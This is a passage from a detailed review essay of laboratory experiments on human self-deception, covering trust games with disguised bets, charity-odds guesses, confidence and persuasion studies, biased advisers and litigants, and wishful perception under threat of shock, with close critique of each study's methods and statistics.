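This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the denials were sincere. The twenty per cent figure comes from a group of nine, so it represents only about two people. Participants also only reported what they believed about their hearts, and someone who lied about trying could have claimed to be reassured to keep her story consistent.

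Even if the denials were sincere, they do not show that anyone held two beliefs. Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of these people believed they had not tried to change their times but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele replied that the second belief explains nothing. To act as they did, people had to want a healthy heart and think that a longer or shorter time would be a sign of one, but they did not have to believe, at any level, that they were acting for that reason. Mele compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but thinks she just wants to be a lawyer. Her motive is hidden from her, but it does not follow that some part of her has identified it.

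Mele seems right about this. People often don't know why they do things, and we don't usually conclude that they know unconsciously. Quattrone and Tversky themselves suggested that the false belief might have arisen because most people think they can't control their pain thresholds, and so would assume that the cold had simply become easier or harder to bear.

Similarly, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman argue in *Effort denial in self-deception* that a person is unsure how much of her behaviour she chose and how much was due to factors outside her control, and that she shifts her estimate towards whichever answer suits her. Self-deception of this kind requires only one belief about an uncertain matter, biased in a flattering direction. In their first experiment, women changed how much pain they tolerated when this would be a good sign for the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of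 their own effort shifted in the opposite direction.

The cold-water test also differs from a bet because it shows what people hoped to find out about themselves rather than what they believed. A person who was sure her heart was healthy and a person who feared it was not could both want a good result, and both might keep their arms in the water longer. To learn what they believed, an experimenter could pay them for correctly predicting the result of a medical examination that they could not influence.

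### Cheating with an excuse

William von Hippel, the psychologist who worked with Trivers on the evolutionary theory, and his colleagues also ran three experiments, with 108, 52 and 143 students. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and had to solve tedious sums on a computer, adding and subtracting ten numbers at a time. The experimenter said that because of a bug, the answer would appear unless the student pressed the space bar in time, and that nobody would be able to tell whether the student had seen it. Students had ten seconds to press the bar in one set of ten problems and one second in another, and the experimenter warned them that some people might find the one-second limit difficult.

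A student who waited for the answer in the slow set must have known that she was cheating, but in the fast set she could tell herself that she had not been quick enough.

The students then tried two unfamiliar tasks, such as telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Regardless of how the students did, the experimenters told them they had done well on one task and badly on the other, then asked how important the skills behind each task were. The experimenters classed students as self-serving if they gave a higher rating to the task they had supposedly done well on. The table shows the average number of answers, out of ten, that the students waited to see.

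| | Self-serving, slow set | Self-serving, fast set | Others, slow set | Others, fast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 4.62 | 6.31 | 3.70 | 4.34 |
| Experiment 2 | 4.11 | 5.61 | 2.56 | 3.35 |
| Experiment 3 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 2.56 | 3.67 |

In every experiment, cheating rose more from the slow set to the fast set among self-serving students than among the others. Von Hippel and colleagues took this to mean that people who flatter themselves are also better at excusing themselves. But once they had controlled for cheating in the slow set, self-serving ratings explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in fast-set cheating. In the third experiment, self-serving students cheated no more than the others in the fast set, and their increase was larger only because they had cheated less in the slow set.

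The third experiment also tested whether one second was long enough to press the bar. The students did another fast set, but this time pressing the bar too late turned a sum with four numbers into one with ten. They missed the deadline on 0.8 problems out of ten, compared with 3.59 when being late gave them the answer. Most of them could evidently press the bar in time when it was in their interest.

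Students saw 1.2 more answers in the fast set than in the slow one, but some of that difference came from real slowness rather than cheating. Subtracting the deadlines they missed when being late hurt them reduces the difference to about half a problem, which was not quite statistically significant.

The remaining half a problem may not be self-deception either. Students might cheat more when they have an excuse because they could use it if anyone challenged them. Nobody asked them whether they could have pressed the bar in time, so there is no stated belief to compare with their behaviour. Von Hippel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no definitive marker of self-deception. They could have learned more by asking the students how often they had been too slow, and then paying them for correctly predicting how often they would miss the deadline when being late made the sums harder. A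 student who really thought she was too slow would predict many misses.

### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and skin conductance. Lying can affect all of these, but so can fear, anger, surprise and mental effort. In the most common kind of test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the matter under investigation with her reactions to other uncomfortable questions, such as whether she has ever stolen anything. In theory, a liar will worry more about the questions on the investigation, and an innocent person more about the others.

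In 2003 the US National Academies reviewed the research on polygraphs and found little basis for expecting them to be extremely accurate. Polygraphs do better than chance but make a significant number of errors, and people may be able to distort the results by biting their tongues or curling their toes. Studies of real investigations can also make the test look better than it is, because researchers often use confessions to check whether the polygraph was right. Examiners usually press for a confession only when someone fails. A liar who passes is therefore unlikely to confess, so the error usually goes uncounted.

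An examiner could also mistake self-deception for lying. Suppose he asks Dana whether her partner would have been selfish, and she sincerely but incorrectly says yes. Her pulse might rise because the question reminds her that she kept eighteen dollars, and the examiner would wrongly conclude that she was lying.

### Sincere falsehoods

Psychologists can use false memories to study how the body reacts when people are sincerely wrong. They can produce these memories by showing people a group of related things and leaving out one that would fit. Many people later "recognise" the missing item. One experiment used this technique with pictures of social scenes and tested 60 people's memory of the contents. The test followed the format of a concealed information test, in which an examiner presents several items and looks for a stronger reaction to the one the person recognises.

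People's skin reacted more strongly when they recognised something they had seen than when they falsely recognised something they had not. A concealed information test treats a strong reaction as a sign of recognition, so the false memories looked like weaker recognition, not like lies. Perhaps seeing an object leaves a richer memory trace than merely expecting to see it. That would explain the difference without assuming that people who remembered a missing object also knew, at some level, that it had been missing. They also had no particular motive to remember it, so the result is only indirect evidence about beliefs that people hold because they want to.

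Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026) studied flattering claims more directly in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*. They asked 32 volunteers to convince a supposed expert in lie detection that they had performed among the best on a series of logic tasks. Before each attempt, the volunteers received random feedback that they were certainly or probably among the best, or certainly or probably among the worst. Regardless of the feedback, they had to answer yes when the expert asked whether they believed they were among the best.

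On average, skin responses were strongest when the feedback had been certain and bad, which made the answer a lie, and weakest when it had been certain and good. Uncertain feedback produced responses in between. Reactions to two preliminary questions did not differ by type of feedback, so the stronger responses were probably not just general agitation from the bad news.

Romano Cappi and colleagues speculate that the uncertain volunteers may have deceived themselves about their performance while their bodies still showed signs of the deception. A simpler explanation is ordinary doubt, since the volunteers had to give an unqualified yes after hearing only that they had probably done well or badly. The researchers asked them how well they had persuaded the expert, but not how confident they were after the feedback that they had done well. Without that second measure, it is impossible to tell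 from the results whether the volunteers had a hidden accurate belief or a single uncertain one.

If holding dual beliefs does produce bodily reactions, it is a poor way to fool other people. Mele points out that an unconscious accurate belief might give a deceiver away, just as a conscious one might. If self-deception evolved to make people more convincing, it would work better in people who did not hold the accurate belief at all. Even a perfect lie detector would then catch only the less effective self-deceivers, who still unconsciously knew the truth.

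## Laboratory experiments in which people bet against what they say

Andreoni and Sanchez ran an experiment that closely resembles Dana's case. They gave people a chance to be selfish, asked them what they had expected of their partners, and then got them to bet on the answer without telling them it was a bet.

### A trust game and a disguised bet

Eighty-two undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, played in anonymous pairs. The sender in each pair started with ten dollars and gave the receiver either all of it or two dollars. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the receiver returned either half or a sixth of the total. If the sender gave all ten dollars, the receiver had thirty and could keep either fifteen or twenty-five. Receivers had to decide in advance how much to return for each amount.

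Each player filled in six decision sheets. On one, the sender's choice always counted. On the others, there was a 5, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent chance that the experimenters would override the sender and transfer the full ten dollars. The receiver would not know whether they had done this, so she could tell herself that a generous transfer was probably not her partner's choice. The share of receivers who would split thirty dollars evenly fell from 32 per cent when the experimenters could not override the sender to 12 per cent when the chance of an override was 60 per cent.

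After collecting the sheets, the experimenters asked each of the 41 receivers how likely it was that her partner had chosen to send ten dollars, and made it clear that she would earn nothing for being accurate. Then they gave her a disguised price list, a form that asked how she would like to be paid. On each row, she could take the outcome of the game she had just played, or a lottery that paid the same high or low amount with known odds. The more likely she thought it was that her partner had sent the money, the sooner she should switch from the lottery to the game. All her earnings except a seven-dollar participation fee depended on these choices. In informal conversations afterwards, participants did not seem to have realised that the form measured their beliefs.

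On average, receivers bet as if senders were about 20 percentage points more generous than the receivers had said. To see which receivers accounted for this gap, Andreoni and Sanchez classified 23 as selfish, because they would have returned only five of the thirty dollars on every sheet, and the other 18 as cooperative. They also classified 23 receivers as sophisticated, because they preferred the game to the lottery almost immediately on the sheet where the experimenters always transferred ten dollars. The game was certain to pay the high amount on that sheet, so anyone who understood the form should have made the same choice.

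Andreoni and Sanchez concluded that the fifteen receivers who were both selfish and sophisticated knew how generous senders were and lied about it. The table shows each group's average answers for the sheet on which the experimenters could not intervene. The share of senders who gave ten dollars on this sheet is 39 per cent in the published paper's tables but around 30 per cent in its text.

| Receivers | Number | Stated chance that the sender gave $10 (%) | Chance implied by bets (%) |
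|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, sophisticated | 15 | 16.3 | 31.2 |
| Selfish, unsophisticated | 8 | 30.6 | 42.8 |
| Cooperative, sophisticated | 8 | 30.0 | 54.7 |
| Cooperative, unsophisticated | 10 | 38.5 | 58.5 |

The selfish and sophisticated receivers said 16 per cent, but their bets implied 31 per cent, which was not significantly different from the true rate. This 15-point gap is the experiment's best evidence that people knew more than they said.

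The published gaps are much larger on some of the other sheets, but they are misleading because the statements and the bets were about different events. The experimenters asked whether the sender had chosen to send ten dollars. The bet paid the high amount whenever the receiver got ten dollars, even if the experimenters had forced the transfer. When the chance of a forced transfer was 60 per cent, the selfish and sophisticated receivers said that 19 per cent of senders would choose to be generous. That belief implies that their chance of getting ten dollars was 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.19, or about 68 per cent, but they bet as if it were 60 per cent. Andreoni and Sanchez report a gap of 41 points here, but the bets were a little more pessimistic than the statements.

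On the sheet where the experimenters always intervened, the same people said that 57 per cent of senders would choose to give ten dollars, and 56 per cent did. Their bets implied a 99 per cent chance of receiving the money because it was certain to arrive. This 42-point gap is the largest in the study, even though the answer was accurate and the bet was sensible. Andreoni and Sanchez relied on this certainty to identify the sophisticated receivers but did not allow for forced transfers when they compared statements with bets.

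### Generous people who bet against their words

Unsophisticated receivers who cooperated also showed a gap, although they had nothing to excuse and so should have had no reason to run down their partners. Their stated estimate that 38.5 per cent of senders were generous was accurate, but they bet as if 58.5 per cent were. The working paper describes them as failing to act on their own beliefs in an overly optimistic way. In the 2020 version, Andreoni and Sanchez call the result "puzzling" and suggest that this group somehow misunderstood the betting form.

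That is plausible for people who had failed the test of understanding, but the sophisticated cooperative receivers had passed it, and their gap on the sheet without intervention was 25 points. There were only eight of them, and the gap was significant only at the 10 per cent level. But with the groups combined, the average gap on that sheet was about 22 points among cooperative receivers and 14 among selfish ones. Andreoni and Sanchez did find significantly larger gaps among selfish receivers, but they added up the differences across all six sheets, including those on which forced transfers distorted the comparison.

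Something other than excuse-making therefore seems to have raised people's bets above their statements. Perhaps the students preferred being paid from a game they had played to an abstract lottery, much as people like betting on themselves. Uncertain people may also have leaned towards the middle rows of the price list. If such effects raised everyone's bets by 15 or 20 points, the selfish and sophisticated receivers might not have been lying when they said 16 per cent. They would still have been too pessimistic about their partners, possibly because of self-deception.

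The selfish receivers also bet on less generosity than the cooperative ones did, as they would if they held a single distorted belief. But this is weak evidence of distortion, because the students chose whether to be selfish, and those who already expected little of other people may have been less willing to share.

Another possible explanation is that people thought harder once money was at stake and changed their minds. Andreoni and Sanchez reject this, arguing that only the selfish and sophisticated group had large, significant gaps. But their tables show significant gaps of 17 to 25 points for the unsophisticated cooperative receivers on five of the six sheets. Extra thought could have changed those people's answers even if it didn't make them more accurate.

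### A belief about a random number

Samad (2024), in *Conveniently pessimistic*, used a similar method but without a partner whom participants could blame. Seventy online workers took part, and Samad dropped eight who had switched back and forth on the price list. Each of the remaining 62 had 100 tokens, worth twelve dollars, and could give 50 of them to a charity chosen from a list of eleven. The charity would then receive either 120 tokens or nothing. Participants knew that its chance of receiving the tokens would be drawn at random, with every multiple of ten from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely.

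Participants guessed the random number on the same screen, before submitting their decisions, and earned nothing for a correct guess. They then learned of a second task in which they could win 120 tokens for themselves. They chose, on each row of a price list, between a lottery with known odds and one with the same unknown chance of winning as the charity's.

On average, the 35 people who did not donate guessed that the chance was 42 per cent but bet as if it was 48 per cent. A t-test, which compares averages, gives a p-value of 0.036, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the answers and is less sensitive to extreme ones, gives 0.076, above the threshold. The 27 donors guessed 55 per cent and bet as if the chance was 52 per cent, and both tests give p-values above the threshold (0.344 and 0.331).

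A significant gap in one group and an insignificant gap in the other do not show that the groups differ. Samad does not compare the two gaps directly in the main text, but refers to a supporting regression in an appendix. The non-donors' guesses were six points below their bets and the donors' were three points above, so the gaps differ by about nine points. If the t-tests compared each person's own two answers, the published figures imply that this difference is about twice its standard error. That would make it barely significant, which is modest evidence from 62 people.

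Most non-donors did not exaggerate much. Only ten of the 35 made a guess more than 10 points from their bet, and nine of those ten guessed lower than they bet. Ten donors also had gaps this large, but four guessed lower and six guessed higher. This fits the idea that a minority of non-donors were making excuses. Some non-donors later said they would have given a different amount if the choice had not been all or nothing. According to Samad, all of these people had also misstated their beliefs about the charity's chances.

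However, a low guess was not necessarily a false statement. Every multiple of ten was equally likely, so a guess of 30 per cent was as likely to be right as a guess of 50. Someone who guesses that a die will land on two can still know that the average roll is three and a half. Similarly, a non-donor could guess 30 per cent and then treat the unknown lottery as an even chance without contradicting herself. People who kept their money do seem to have favoured lower guesses, but they may not have said anything they didn't believe.

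If the non-donors had really come to believe that the odds were poor, they should have been less willing than donors to accept the unknown lottery for themselves. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they bet, so if the non-donors were deceiving themselves, the self-deception did not extend to their own chances of winning.

### Beliefs about others, with and without payment

One weakness of both experiments is that participants sorted themselves into the selfish and generous groups. Di Tella and Perez-Truglia designed a sharing game that avoids this, because the experimenters decided how much each player could take. In the version published in 2015, with two more co-authors, the partner could accept a side payment in return for reducing the total available to the pair. Players who could take more were more likely to believe that their partners had accepted the side payment.

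In one version, the experimenters paid nothing for a correct guess so that players could express their beliefs without losing money. These answers could have been lies, but when there was a prize for accuracy, players who could take more still risked it on a harsher view of their partners. We would expect this if the temptation had distorted their beliefs, although a player who cared enough about her excuse might also have given up the prize to defend it.

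Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and some changes to the design, and did not find the effect. If anything, players' beliefs leaned in the opposite direction. Verrina concluded that self-serving beliefs about other people in games like this are sensitive to the details of the setting and hard to detect.

Xue's (2023) doctoral thesis at Monash University, *Experimental evidence on the role of beliefs in prosocial behaviour*, describes a related experiment by Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber. Players who took more from another participant were more likely to think that participant selfish, but on average, players were no more pessimistic than uninvolved observers. A motive to take money should have made the players more pessimistic than the observers, so it seems more likely that people who already thought badly of others took more.

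Xue's own experiment, with Lata Gangadharan and Philip Grossman, tested whether the way researchers ask about a belief affects how flattering that belief is. Online participants could donate 40 cents of their earnings to charity, with a 10 per cent chance that the experimenters would carry out the donation, and 57 per cent chose to donate. The participants then estimated how many of ten earlier participants had chosen to donate.

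One group received nothing for accuracy, and another could earn 40 cents for guessing the exact number. A third group used a price list, choosing between a lottery with known odds and a payment equal to what an earlier participant had given. The table shows the average estimates, out of ten.

| | Non-donors | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 2.94 | 5.90 |
| 40 cents for a correct answer | 3.57 | 6.29 |
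| Price list | 5.21 | 5.28 |

Non-donors greatly underestimated how many people had given, and the simple payment did not significantly change their answers. Most of the error disappeared with the price list, so the method affected the answers. But each participant was in only one group, so these figures do not show anyone betting against their own statement.

The size of the incentive does not explain why the flattering belief persisted under the simple payment but disappeared under the price list, because a wrong guess costs more under the simple payment. Xue gives the example of a group in which half the people donate. Someone who guesses two out of ten instead of five reduces her chance of earning the simple payment from 25 per cent to 4, which costs her about eight cents. On the price list, the same error reduces her chance of winning from 64 per cent to 61, which costs her about one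 cent.

Xue attributes this to the price list directing people's attention to money and away from what their answer implies about them. In a further test, the experimenters told people that the price list measured how likely they thought others were to donate. Non-donors' estimates were still much higher than without payment, so the effect did not depend on concealing the list's purpose. The format of the question may be a better explanation than the payment, since it is hard to see why a liar or a self-deceiver would give up a convenient answer for a cent.

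The price list may have drawn everyone towards the middle. Donors and non-donors both ended up just above five out of ten, and because the true figure was 5.7, an uninformed choice near the midpoint would look like an accurate belief. To check this, Xue asked another 51 people how they had chosen, and more than 90 per cent said they had thought about how likely an earlier participant was to donate. But someone can think about a likelihood, feel unsure and settle on the middle. An experiment in which only 20 per cent of people gave would be more informative, because people with accurate beliefs would then choose differently from people who settled on the middle out of caution.

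The non-donors' pessimism may not have been an excuse for refusing this particular request either. When the experimenters asked for estimates first and then surprised people with the request, those who refused had already given an average estimate of 3.71, compared with 5.96 among those who donated. Xue suggests that people who rarely give have learned to think poorly of others through a lifetime of refusing requests. Non-donors might also assume that other people are like them. Xue objects that donors would then overestimate giving, which they did not do significantly. But if people in general expect too little generosity, assuming that others are like them would bring donors' estimates closer to the truth and move non-donors' estimates further from it.

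### Lying to the experimenter or to oneself

If some people in the trust game did bet on a more accurate belief than the one they stated, they could have been lying or could have held both beliefs. In the published paper, Andreoni and Sanchez say that these players lied intentionally. They were more cautious in their working paper on the same experiment, *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?* (2014). There they wrote that the bets showed these players "knowing, at some level" that they had no justification. They doubted that the players believed their own lies, but left the question open.

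Disguising the bet makes an accurate belief more likely to show up in it, but cannot show whether the person was aware of that belief when she made her statement. A liar would drop her story because she does not realise that the bet is a check on it. A self-deceiver might also act on what she knows, because nothing reminds her of the belief she is protecting.

The participants' anonymity is more informative. In the trust game, the experimenters hid people's roles from one another, for instance by having everyone roll a die although only the senders' rolls mattered. But the experimenters collected the prediction sheets, so the receivers still had someone to impress. Samad's participants worked at home for a researcher who knew them only by a random code, and no partner was judging them, so they had less reason to lie for the sake of their reputations.

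Samad therefore suggests that they were protecting their image of themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews a large body of economic work on this motive, in which people process information in ways that help them keep a valued view of who they are. But Samad also describes the non-donors as deliberately overstating their pessimism, which is hard to reconcile with protecting their self-image. A woman who knows she is exaggerating should not be reassured by the exaggeration. For it to reassure her, she would have to avoid noticing what she was doing, or be expressing a feeling about the odds rather than a serious estimate.

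A receiver in the trust game could not know how many students would be generous, so she could have been sincerely wrong, and nobody could have proved that she was lying. But Samad's participants knew the exact odds, so they had no ambiguous evidence to misread, and a researcher who had set the odds himself was unlikely to accept a low guess as a good excuse. Their low guesses are therefore less likely to have been sincere false beliefs or calculated lies, and more likely to have come from a passing, half-serious pessimism that they dropped when their own winnings were at stake.

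The trust game's excuse was also weaker than it looks. Each selfish receiver had agreed in advance to keep twenty-five of the thirty dollars if her partner sent everything. On the sheet without intervention, a partner who sent everything must have been generous, so doubting that he would send it could not justify the plan. The excuse made more sense when the experimenters might have forced the transfer. Receivers learned about the prediction question only after handing in their decisions, so their answers could only have helped them explain a selfish choice they had already made.

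If the 15-point gap among the selfish and sophisticated receivers is real, lying is probably the better explanation. These receivers had an audience, a story nobody could disprove, and no need for it until the experimenters asked. For Samad's non-donors, a mild form of self-deception or an expressive answer is more likely. But none of these experiments varied who would see the statement, which would be the most direct way to tell these explanations apart. The experimenters could randomly assign half of the receivers to hand in their predictions in person and the other half to drop unmarked sheets into a box, then compare the two groups' average predictions.

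## Laboratory experiments in which the flattering belief survives payment for accuracy

In the trust game and the charity experiment, people said one thing when nothing depended on it and bet on something else. In other experiments, people have bet on the flattering belief. For these, the useful comparison is between people who have a motive to hold that belief and people who don't, and it works only if the groups don't otherwise differ in ways that could affect their beliefs.

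### Convincing an employer

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested von Hippel and Trivers's idea that people overrate themselves to persuade others. In Munich, 288 participants took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them, the "contestants", that they would later meet "employers" face to face. Contestants could earn fifteen euros if an employer judged them to be in the top two of their group. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

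Everyone then stated how likely they were to be in the top two, using a price list with a three-euro prize. They had spent 15 minutes learning how the method worked, and the experimenters stressed that no other participant would see the answers. On average, contestants put their chances at 62.0 per cent, and the others put theirs at 57.8. Both averages are too high, because only half of each group can be in its top two. The prospect of an interview added about four points.

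On its own, this result is only just statistically significant, and it would not be significant without one member of the comparison group who gave a figure of 5 per cent. But in a follow-up experiment with 400 people, the difference was 6.4 points, and the two samples together leave little doubt that the effect is real.

However, the payment for accuracy was a weak deterrent against giving answers that contestants did not believe. By the formula for price lists, someone who overstates her chances by 4.2 points with a three-euro prize loses about a quarter of a cent. If only one contestant in five exaggerated, by 21 points each, each of them lost about seven cents.

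It is less clear why they would have wanted to, since the employers never saw these answers. Schwardmann and van der Weele checked whether people were trying to look consistent to the experimenter, to feel less guilty about lying later, or to enjoy the thought of winning, and found no evidence for any of these. The effect was stronger among people who thought confidence would help in the interviews, as the theory predicts. But announcing a contest may have made people keener to bet on themselves. Benoît and colleagues estimated that a preference for betting on oneself inflated answers by about 18 per cent in their experiment. If it inflated the contestants' answers by an extra 7 per cent, that would account for the whole difference.

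Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence persuades employers. Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a coloured ball. Black was three times as likely as red for contestants who had been in the top two, and the odds were reversed for the rest. Some people got the wrong colour by luck, which made them more or less confident than others who had done equally well. In each interview, the contestant said one sentence, stating the chance that she had been in the top two. The employer had a few seconds to study her face and body language, and later bet on whether she had been in the top two.

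Each extra point of confidence that a contestant gained from a lucky ball raised the employer's estimate by about a third of a point. The effect was almost as large after allowing for the number she said aloud, so if two contestants both said 70 per cent, the employer tended to give a higher estimate to the one who was privately more confident. This comes close to testing the central claim of von Hippel and Trivers's theory, but these contestants got their confidence from an honest signal, not from self-deception. The effect is also small. The prospect of an interview added four points to a contestant's confidence, which at this rate would raise an employer's estimate by little more than one point.

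In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies. If the theory is right, sincere confidence should help contestants more when employers have had this training. But by chance, nearly all the contestants in these sessions drew a ball that matched their performance, so nobody could separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

### Persuading with an essay

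In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave participants a general-knowledge test with 30 questions. Half wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their score and rank. The other half made the estimates first. Each estimate could earn up to two dollars if it was among the most accurate.

In an online experiment with 600 people, the essay writers thought they had beaten 72.9 per cent of the others, compared with 69.8 per cent for people who made their estimates first. This 3.1-point difference is smaller than either difference in Munich, although a rank and a probability are not quite the same measure. Among 100 students in a laboratory, the difference was 6.8 points but not statistically significant.

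The guesses about scores are harder to describe as self-deception. Writing the essay made people more confident both online and in the laboratory, but it made them overconfident about their scores only in the laboratory. There, essay writers guessed 1.3 questions too high and the others 1.6 too low. Online, both groups got just under 24 questions right. The essay writers guessed 23.2 and the others 22.5, so both groups were too modest on average, and the essay writers were closer to the truth.

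Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Online, essay writers had been right on 80 per cent of the questions they chose, almost exactly their overall score. The others had been right on 67 per cent of theirs, because they picked questions they were more likely to have got wrong, perhaps to settle their doubts. The essay writers chose flattering questions only in the laboratory, where they did 12 points better on them than on the whole test.

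The feedback seems to explain much of the difference in beliefs. Among online participants who chose their own feedback, essay writers guessed 1.2 questions higher than other people with the same actual score, but only 0.2 higher than people who had seen equally good feedback. They may simply have believed the feedback, without allowing for how they had chosen it.

The working paper concludes that the extra confidence made the essays more persuasive. In the published version, Soldà and colleagues (2020) call the evidence for this "suggestive". Their caution is justified because someone who has just seen that she got eight out of ten questions right has better material for an essay, whatever she believes about the rest of the test.

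### Hearing only one side

*Self-persuasion* is a shift in a person's belief towards a position they were assigned or paid to defend. Yunhao Zhang and David Rand (2025) argue in *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* that such a shift is not always self-deception. An experimenter could check whether a shift is self-deception by paying one group to persuade others and a second group only to summarise one side.

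The summarisers would make a good comparison group because they spend their time on one side's arguments but have nobody to convince and gain nothing by believing what they write. If their beliefs moved too, exposure to those arguments would be enough to move them. Only additional movement among the persuaders could then come from a motive to deceive.

Exposure to arguments could change a belief by itself. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question, and each should multiply the odds in favour of its side by 1.2. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and considers all twenty will stay there. Someone who has to defend one side might think of eight arguments for it and two against. The six extra arguments multiply the odds by 1.2⁶, or about three, so she ends at 75 per cent. She has weighed every argument correctly but has treated the ones she thought of as a fair sample, when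 her task determined which ones she looked for. Paying her for accuracy will not correct this unless it makes her look for the arguments she missed.

Selective exposure can be a form of self-deception, as Mele held, if someone avoids the other side's arguments because she wants them to be wrong. But a person can also ignore those arguments without that wish, because her job is to write a speech for one side. She gains if her audience believes the speech, and preparing it may change her own mind as a side effect. The two people could read the same pages, reach the same belief and make the same bets.

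This creates a difficulty for any experiment that compares people who have a motive with people who do not. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but giving people a motive usually gives them a task too, so the comparison group needs the same task without the motive. Soldà and colleagues' essay writers had already argued in their own favor when they estimated their scores, and the other group had not. Debaters assigned a side by coin toss pose the same problem. The Munich experiment is less vulnerable because contestants bet before they had said anything. They may still have rehearsed their arguments silently, and nobody asked the comparison group to spend those minutes thinking of reasons why they might have done well.

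### Advisers and litigants

Experimenters can keep the task constant and change only when people learn what they stand to gain. The economist Uri Gneezy and colleagues asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and offered them a commission on one of them. Some advisers learned about the commission before they assessed the investments, and others learned about it only afterwards. Advisers who knew beforehand were more likely to recommend the investment with the commission.

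The commission was the same in both cases, so greed alone cannot explain the difference. An adviser who has already decided which investment is better can earn the commission on the worse one only by giving advice she knows is bad. If she learns about the commission first, she can give more weight to whatever favours that investment and never conclude that it is worse. No one asked her to argue for either investment while she assessed them, so the financial motive is a more plausible cause here than in the essay experiment.

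Chen and Gesche looked at what advisers later chose for themselves as well as what they recommended to clients. They offered some advisers a bonus for recommending the riskiest of three investments, one designed to appeal only to people who like risk. About half of these advisers recommended it, compared with 4 per cent of advisers without a bonus. After the bonus ended, the advisers who had been offered it were still much more likely than the others to recommend the risky investment, and were also much more likely to choose it for themselves.

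Lying to earn a commission would not by itself lead an adviser to pick the same product with her own money. But Chen and Gesche explain that choice by her wish to see herself as incorruptible. If she picked something safer for herself, she would be admitting that the commission had influenced her advice. She could therefore pick the same product without having changed her mind about it. How much risk to take is also partly a matter of taste, so her choice need not rest on a false belief.

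The economist Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) used a question with a correct answer. Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit between an injured motorcyclist and a driver. Both students read the same documents from a real case and predicted how much a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. They then tried to settle, and both lost money in legal costs if they failed.

When students knew their roles before reading the case, which was worth up to $100,000, those playing the motorcyclist made predictions about $18,500 higher on average than those playing the driver. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $7,000. In the first group, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent in the second. A later replication found an effect about half as large, so these figures probably overstate the effect.

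Both sides read the same pages, but a student who knows she will be suing may read as a lawyer would, noting the facts she can use. This is again one-sided exposure, but caused by her attention instead of the choice of documents. To separate this effect from wishful reading, an experimenter could ask a third group, with no stake in the case, to list the facts that help the motorcyclist, and then pay them to predict the award.

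### Cheaters who trust their scores

In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) studied people who, unlike the participants in these experiments, had no one else to persuade or bargain with. Seventy-one participants took four ten-question tests of general knowledge and earned 25 cents for every correct answer. For some of them, the first test had the answers printed at the bottom. The instructions allowed them to check their answers but asked them to do their own work.

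People with the answers reported an average score of 7.9 on that test, compared with 4.5 for people without them. Everyone then looked over each of the remaining tests, which came without answers, and predicted how they would do. The table shows the average predictions and scores.

| | Had answers on test 1: predicted | Had answers on test 1: scored | No answers: predicted | No answers: scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
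| Test 2 | 6.28 | 4.94 | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Test 3 | 5.72 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 4.77 |
| Test 4 | 5.53 | 5.11 | 5.03 | 4.86 |

The people who had been able to cheat overestimated their next score by 1.3 questions. The error halved after one honest test and was no longer significant after two. Their first prediction was already well below the 7.9 they had just scored, so they had discounted most of the help they got from the answers.

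Participants in this experiment earned nothing for accurate predictions, so a cheater might have predicted a high score just to avoid giving herself away. But in one of the similar experiments Chance and colleagues ran in 2011, they paid for accurate predictions, and people who had seen the answers still predicted too high and lost money as a result. In the 2015 experiment, the overestimates were also larger among people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception, and were unrelated to scores on a questionnaire about managing other people's impressions. This is some evidence that the predictions were sincere, although the self-deception questionnaire also relies on self-report.

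But a sincere mistake may have nothing to do with vanity. People who have seen an answer find it hard to judge whether they would have known it, and they may think they were about to write it down anyway. Chance and colleagues suggest comparing people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about others. If people who have seen the answers also expect too much of a stranger who used the answers, the error does not depend on wanting to feel clever.

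In a second experiment, with 148 people, the third test also came with answers. Those who had them overestimated their score on the fourth test by 0.47 questions, and Chance and colleagues concluded that another opportunity to cheat had revived the self-deception. The evidence for this is weak, because an error of 0.47 is about what we would expect if the original illusion was still fading. In the first experiment, people who had cheated only once still overestimated their scores by 0.66 questions after one honest test and by 0.42 after two.

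### Electric shocks and lost money

The clearest evidence that a motive can change a belief comes from experiments without arguments, essays or an audience. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) connected 60 people to a device that could give them mild electric shocks. Participants saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it leaned left or right. In some series of patterns, the left-leaning ones were threatening, and in others the right-leaning ones were. A threatening pattern brought a shock one time in three, whatever the participant answered.

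People were about four percentage points less accurate when the pattern was threatening. They tended to see the pattern that meant they were safe. The bias was largest, at about eight points, for the patterns that were hardest to tell apart.

One alternative explanation is that participants with no idea which way the pattern leaned said "safe" without believing it, since they could expect the same payment from either answer. But participants also bet on how confident they were, and a pure guess would have carried a confidence of 50 per cent, which would not have biased these bets. The bias in the bets was nearly as large, at about three points. Participants might also have thought that their answers caused the shocks. In the 2019 working paper, Engelmann and colleagues report that only 35 of the 60 completely rejected this idea afterwards, but that the bias was slightly larger among those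 35.

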